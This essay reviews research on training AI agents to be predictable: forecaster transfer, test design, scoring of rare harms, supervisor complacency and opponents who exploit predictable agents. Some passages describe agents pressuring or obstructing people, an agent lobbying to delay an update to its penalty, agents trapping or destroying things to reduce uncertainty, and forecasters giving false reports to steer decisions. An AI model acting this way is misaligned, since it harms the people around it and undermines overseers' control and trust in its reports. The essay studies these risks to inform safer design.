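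Forecasts of rare failures face a similar problem. Schwarzer and Niekum used real chatbot prompts marked as toxic to test forecasts of a language model's worst-case probability of beginning a reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a forecaster who sees only the common inputs cannot predict the rare behaviour. Their remedy is to train the model to be forecastable, which requires including the rare inputs, or similar ones, in training.

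### Whether forecasters carry over

A forecaster can also fail in a new environment because of its own limits. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a program to tell successful runs of language-model agents from failed ones. On runs by a model absent from its training data, the program reached an average AUROC of 0.795 when trained on one other model and 0.835 when trained on two. It reached about 0.86 when its training data included the tested model. The second model added no new tasks, so the improvement came from the wider variety of agents.

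On new benchmarks, however, the program did no better than a version without this training, regardless of how many benchmarks it had learned from. The patterns that separate success from failure seem to differ more between kinds of task than between agents.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) reports more success with a similar transfer. The researchers trained a forecaster to predict whether a language model would answer consistently when run again, and how sensitive its answers were to changes in the question. The forecaster's training included no numerical questions from a fact-checking dataset, but it predicted the model's behaviour on them better than two frontier models that had not been trained as forecasters. Fine-tuning the forecaster for up to about 600 steps improved its predictions on three entirely new datasets, though its predictions of consistency remained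 weaker on one of them, TreeCut. These were question-answering tasks, so the results may not hold for agents that take many actions.

### A fair test

A convincing test would compare agents that earn the same return, because an agent can be easy to predict simply by doing nothing. Researchers could train agents with several penalty weights, plot return against log loss for each method, and compare the curves at equal return. Kobayashi and Yamanaka made a similar comparison on a small scale to illustrate their smoothing method, plotting only agents with returns of around 200.

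The baselines should be equally well tuned and should include simple alternatives, such as an ordinary agent that always chooses its most probable action and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Researchers should also check what causes any gain. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suspect that the excellent results of some earlier smoothing methods came indirectly, from smoothing the agents' estimates of future reward. In their own tests, no single change to the older method improved it significantly, but removing any one change from the new version made it much worse.

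To find out whether outsiders benefit, the researchers should train new forecasters on recordings of the finished agents and test them at several horizons, without revealing the next action. The forecasters should range from a simple rule, such as repeating the last action, to a large neural network, and some tests should use human forecasters. At least one forecaster should not be used to train the agents or choose the penalty weight, because the researchers might otherwise select agents that suit the forecasters they test with.

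When a robot's position is continuous, its entropy depends on the unit of length. Switching from metres to centimetres adds 6.64 bits for each coordinate, so an entropy rate of −2 in one task and 1 in another doesn't show which agent is more predictable. It is better to compare how much each forecaster improves on a simple reference forecast, such as the overall frequency of each position. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest a related measure, the divergence from a uniform distribution.

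Testing transfer between environments requires two experiments. In the first, researchers fix the method and its settings, then train new agents in environments not used during development. In the second, they move trained agents into changed environments without further training, and compare the original forecaster with a new one trained on recordings of the agents in those environments. If only the original forecaster does badly, the agents are still predictable, but outsiders have to learn their behaviour again. If both do badly, the agents have probably become harder to predict.

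The environments could come in pairs that differ in one feature. For instance, one simulated hospital could have two equally fast corridors, and the other could have one fast and one slow. If agents can become predictable with little loss of reward mainly where many policies are equally good, the penalty should reduce task reward less in the first hospital.

Finally, the test needs enough training runs to detect a loss of return. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report that return in HalfCheetah varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1,150. With that much variation, researchers would need about 20 agents per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference from plain PPO at the 5% significance level, and about 300 to detect a 5% difference. They would also need to test varied environments, because more runs in one environment don't show whether the result holds in others.

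## Side effects of training for predictability

Training for predictability rewards an agent for anything that lowers the chosen measure of unpredictability, which can include behaviour the designer did not want. Even when the training works as intended, it can help the agent's opponents or lead supervisors to check the agent less.

### Rare harm in an average score

Suppose the hospital robot blocks a fire exit once in 100,000 steps, and the forecaster always gives this a probability of one in a million. Her log loss is 19.9 bits each time it happens, but this adds only about 0.0002 bits to her average loss per step. If the robot also reaches its junction once every 100 steps and turns left 90% of the time, those turns add 0.0047 bits, over 20 times as much, so anyone trying to lower the average would start with them.

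In principle, a predictability penalty still discourages the harmful action, because the agent loses $19.9k$ in reward each time it takes that action. But the penalty can't have any effect until the action occurs during training, and there is a 90% chance that the action never occurs in 10,000 steps. The penalty also disappears if the forecaster learns to predict exactly when the action will occur.

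A supervisor can instead ask for forecasts of the harmful event itself, and check how many events the forecaster catches and how many false alarms she raises. Scoring the probabilities in such forecasts takes care. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that scoring forecasters only on cases where an extreme event occurred encourages them to exaggerate its probability. Here are three forecasters who each give the same probability of harm at every step, when the true frequency is 0.001%:

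| Probability given to harm | Average loss, all steps (bits) | Average loss, steps with harm (bits) | Average loss, worst 0.1% of steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The honest forecaster scores best over all steps. On the steps with harm, the 50% forecast scores best, though it gives no useful warning. Averaging over only the worst 0.1% of steps gives the 1% forecast the best score, though it is a thousand times too high. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 whenever harm occurs would also make 1% the best forecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* cites a general proof that a proper score stops being proper when its weights depend on the outcome.

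Weights that depend only on the situation avoid this problem. The hospital could count every step near a fire exit 1,000 times, whether or not the robot blocks the exit, and honest forecasts would still score best.

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) recommends another option, the censored likelihood rule, for some comparisons of forecasts. When a harmful action occurs, the forecaster's loss depends on the probability she gave to that action. Otherwise, it depends only on the total probability she gave to harmless actions, so confusing left turns with right turns doesn't increase her loss. For forecasts of a quantity, such as the cost of damage, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) splits the score into two parts, one of which emphasizes extreme values, and averages both over the same set of events.

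These scores still need examples of harm. At one occurrence in 100,000 steps, a million steps of testing would contain about ten.

### Pressure on the people nearby

Agents can earn a reward for predictability without becoming more useful. One agent stood still in front of a sticky door, and another walked towards the wrong goal because an observer expected it to. Both changed only their own behaviour, but an agent may also be able to change how people behave.

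*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) considers a highly capable agent that runs a car factory. The designers add a penalty that applies when the agent expects production to vary too much. This discourages the agent from making risky investments and encourages it to gather information. But the penalty also gives the agent an incentive to pressure people to be more predictable if their activities could affect production.

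A similar incentive could arise in the hospital. Suppose nurses leave a bed in the left corridor on one day in ten, which adds 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the robot's route each day. The robot can prevent this by parking in front of the beds so that nobody can move them, but doing so lowers its task reward by 0.2 units per day. If the penalty includes this uncertainty, the robot gains by obstructing the nurses whenever $k$ exceeds about 0.43.

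Holtman points out that safety engineers already try to make people more predictable, as road designers do with signs and markings. But an agent might pressure people to be predictable so strongly that it threatens their freedom or dignity.

The proposed remedy lets people change the penalty through a protected terminal. Normally, an agent might try to stop them because the change could lower its future reward. Holtman's design adds a balancing term that offsets any change in the agent's expected reward, so the agent has less reason to interfere. In a simulated factory, an agent without this term lobbied people to delay an update, while an agent with it never did. The simulation did not include an uncertainty penalty, and the remedy works only if people notice the pressure and can still reach the terminal.

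*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides experimental evidence that agents can learn to control their surroundings to reduce uncertainty. The agents had no task and received reward only for keeping their estimates of the world's state certain and similar to earlier estimates. The agents learned to freeze moving particles in a small grid, stop or trap a bouncing box in a simulated room, and shoot approaching monsters in a video game.

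When agents were instead rewarded for gaining information, they found and watched the moving objects but generally left them alone. Agents trained with SMiRL, which rewards familiar observations, tended to hide from the objects.

These experiments used only three training runs per method, and the games gave the agents ways to stop the objects. The agents were also rewarded for reducing their own uncertainty, not an outside observer's. Rhinehart and colleagues nevertheless warn that several robots trained this way might learn to disable one another, and that a robot without safeguards might trap or destroy living things. It might instead cooperate with living things if it expected cooperation to reduce future uncertainty more.

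PARL's penalty also counts randomness in the surroundings, and its agents gave up reward to switch off moving obstacles in one grid world. A designer could reduce the incentive to change the surroundings by using a forecaster who can see them and penalizing only her errors in predicting the agent's actions. A robot, for example, would then gain nothing by keeping beds out of a corridor if the forecaster could already predict how it would respond to them. She might still find the robot easier to predict in a quiet corridor, so some incentive could remain.

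### Forecasters that change what they forecast

A forecaster may have a similar incentive if its score depends on accuracy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a program that recommends news articles and is judged by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The program can raise its score by making better predictions, or by attracting users whose clicks are easier to predict and driving others away.

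They first tested this incentive in a simple prediction task. A program had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other less variable on the next step, which reduced later errors. Ordinary training, which adjusts a program to reduce its current error, did not teach the program to do this. Population-based training, which trains many programs and replaces the worst with copies of the best, often did when the population was large.

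In a news service simulated by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The simulation was built so that recommendations would influence users, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in real services. It does show that changing the training method can make a program exploit such influence more, even when accuracy is scored the same way.

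To fix this, they moved programs between copies of the environment during training, so that each program's influence would benefit whichever program came next. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Competition between forecasters

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studies a forecaster that advises a decision-maker. The forecaster predicts what would happen under each available action, the decision-maker takes the action that looks best, and the forecaster receives a score for its prediction about that action. Nobody can check its predictions about the actions not taken.

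In Hudson's example, action 1 has a 50% chance of a good result and action 2 has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker takes action 1, and the forecaster's expected log loss is 1 bit. If it falsely reports 20% for action 1 and honestly reports 25% for action 2, the decision-maker takes action 2, and the expected loss is 0.811 bits. The forecaster can therefore lower its expected loss by steering the decision-maker towards the worse but more predictable action.

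Hudson cites a proof that no *symmetric* scoring rule can prevent this when there is a single forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to specify which ones are good.

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters compete. Let $s(p_{i,a},q_a)$ be the expected score of forecaster $i$'s prediction $p_{i,a}$ for the chosen action $a$, where $q_a$ gives the true probabilities and a higher score is better. With $n$ forecasters, each receives

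$$S_i = s(p_{i,a},q_a)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_{j,a},q_a).$$

This makes the competition zero-sum. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action no longer helps a forecaster, because the other forecasters also find that action easier to predict.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for disagreements between forecasters. One option is to use only the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one forecaster gives action 1 a 20% chance while the other honestly gives it 50%. The decision-maker uses the 50% forecast and still takes action 1. The dishonest forecaster's expected loss is 1.32 bits and the honest one's is 1 bit, so the dishonest one scores −0.32.

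Hudson proves that, with this rule, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own predictions. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The rule guarantees honest predictions about the best action, but forecasters may still make false predictions about actions the decision-maker doesn't take. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum competition of this form can provide the required incentives for honesty.

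In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition became better at predicting the chosen action but worse at predicting the results of all eight, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum competition, predictions and decisions kept improving. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned. When the competing forecasts differed slightly, it did this faster than removing the incentive to steer.

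Hudson's forecasters only give advice, so applying the result to overseeing agents is an inference. It seems most relevant when a forecasting model helps a supervisor choose among an agent's proposed plans. A single model trained for accuracy might then make a better but unpredictable plan look bad. Adding a competing model could remove that incentive.

Competition between forecasters would not remove the agent's own incentive to influence people. An agent rewarded for being predictable still benefits when all the forecasters become more accurate. Rewarding it for the difference between two forecasters' scores wouldn't help, because it would then have no reason to become more predictable to both.

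### Opponents who learn to predict the agent

Forecasts of an agent's actions can help a supervisor stop harmful ones, but an opponent can also use them to block useful ones. In the workshop paper *SARL*, Shymanski and Sen (2026) trained agents to cross a 10×10 grid to a goal while an opponent placed obstacles in their way. The opponent didn't know where the goal was, and it predicted the agent's next move with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the agent's situation.

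After each episode, the agent received the reward

$$R=(1-|\lambda|)P+\lambda(2A-1),$$

where $P$ is 1 if it reached the goal and −1 if it failed, and $A$ is the share of its moves that the tree predicted correctly. A positive $\lambda$ rewards the agent for being predictable and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it for concealment. At $\lambda=0$, only the goal matters.

Shymanski and Sen trained five agents at each setting for 750 episodes. They then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes against an opponent that retrained its tree every 10 episodes on the agent's most recent moves. The table gives averages for the last 100 episodes of training and testing:

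| $\lambda$ | Reached goal, training (%) | Forecast accuracy, training (%) | Reached goal, testing (%) | Forecast accuracy, testing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 56.6 | 41.9 | 12.6 | 77.0 |
| −0.8 | 94.0 | 42.8 | 21.2 | 76.9 |
| −0.5 | 97.8 | 46.8 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| 0 | 98.8 | 46.2 | 18.0 | 80.6 |
| 0.5 | 98.2 | 45.6 | 24.2 | 72.7 |
| 0.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 9.2 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 45.5 | 0.8 | 83.9 |

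Forecast accuracy during training was a poor guide to how easily an opponent could exploit the agents. It stayed between 42% and 47% at every setting, then rose to between 70% and 84% in testing. The opponent could learn the agents' habits in testing because their policies were fixed and they always took the move they valued most. During training, the agents made some random moves to explore, and their policies kept changing.

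Even accuracy in testing doesn't fully explain the results. The trees predicted agents at $\lambda=-1$ and $\lambda=-0.8$ equally well, but the agents at $\lambda=-0.8$ reached the goal more often. Shymanski and Sen suggest that it matters where the forecasts are correct. Predicting a move at a narrow gap near the goal may let the opponent stop the agent, while predicting a move in open space may achieve little. An average over all moves doesn't show this difference, just as it doesn't show rare harm.

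Agents moderately rewarded for either concealment or predictability reached the goal more often than agents trained only for the goal, but the confidence intervals overlap. At $\lambda=0.5$, agents were also less predictable in testing than those at $\lambda=0$, although they were rewarded for predictability. With five agents per setting, this difference may also be due to chance.

At $\lambda=1$, the formula gives no reward for reaching the goal, and the agents rarely reached it even in training, so the very poor results at that setting do not show that predictability alone causes failure. The study also covers only one game. It does not test how much the opponent's accuracy would rise against an arbitrary fixed policy, so it is unclear how much the reward itself contributed.

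### Information for supervisors only

A designer can try to make an agent predictable only to its supervisor, as with the security robot that shares the key to its patrol route with its owner. Let $X$ be what everyone can see and $K$ be information that only the supervisor has, such as the key. The supervisor's advantage in predicting action $A$ is

$$H(A\mid X)-H(A\mid X,K)=I(A;K\mid X).$$

If the key decides between two equally likely corridors, this advantage is 1 bit per turn. The agent could also send its plan to the supervisor over a private channel, or the supervisor could use a forecaster that reads the agent's activations. To test such a method, researchers would have to measure both forecasters' losses while the opponent keeps learning.

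An opponent who stole the key could predict the whole patrol. Secrecy also makes the robot harder to predict for harmless outsiders, such as a nurse who needs to know which corridor to keep clear. If the robot signals its turn to her, a thief in the same corridor can see the signal.

Shymanski and Sen suggest that future agents could switch between concealment and predictability depending on whether their partner is hostile or cooperative. Such an agent would have to identify its partner correctly, and an opponent could try to pose as a supervisor.

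### Too much trust

People may trust a predictable agent more than an unpredictable one that performs equally well. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 30 people who defended simulated cities from missiles. A software agent aimed the gun, but the person could correct its aim and decided when to fire.

The agents' errors were either mostly in one direction, such as above and to the right of the target, or scattered around it. The researchers matched the agents' accuracy, so that both reliable agents hit about 70% of missiles on their own and both unreliable ones hit about 30%. People then played with each agent in 90-second rounds:

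| Agent | Trust (1–11) | Time the person spent aiming (seconds) | Missiles destroyed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, consistent errors | 7.82 | 5.3 | 82% |
| Reliable, scattered errors | 6.28 | 10.6 | 72% |
| Unreliable, consistent errors | 2.16 | 24.2 | 60% |
| Unreliable, scattered errors | 2.17 | 27.7 | 58% |

Predictable errors raised trust only when the agent was reliable. The extra trust may have been justified, because people could compensate for a consistent error and destroyed more missiles with that agent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that predictability makes people trust an agent too much.

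*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* provides more direct evidence about automation that fails at a steady rate. In its experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability was constant. This supports the concern about predictable agents only indirectly, because a system can fail at a steady rate without its actions being predictable.

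*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that even experts become complacent when using automation, and that simple practice does not prevent this. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely when a system is highly reliable, particularly if people receive no explanation of its behaviour.

People may also keep trusting a system after it changes. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which a system's initial reliability affected people's trust, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability. A supervisor who has learned to trust a predictable agent could therefore be slow to notice that it behaves differently in a new environment.

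Researchers are less sure why people miss failures. One possible reason is that their minds wander when a system seems dependable. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested this with 16 people and found that mind wandering did not depend on the system's reliability, but a study this small could have missed a modest effect.

A supervisor's complacency could cancel the benefit of fewer unexpected actions. Suppose an unpredictable agent takes 100 harmful actions a year and its supervisor misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. Training then reduces them to 20 a year. If the supervisor becomes complacent and misses more than half of those, more than 10 will get through.

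The hospital could measure her miss rate by occasionally adding a harmless, simulated error to the robot's log. These errors would have to resemble ones the robot might really make. The tests would also give her regular practice at finding errors without making the robot less reliable, but it is still unknown whether they would keep supervisors of predictable agents alert.
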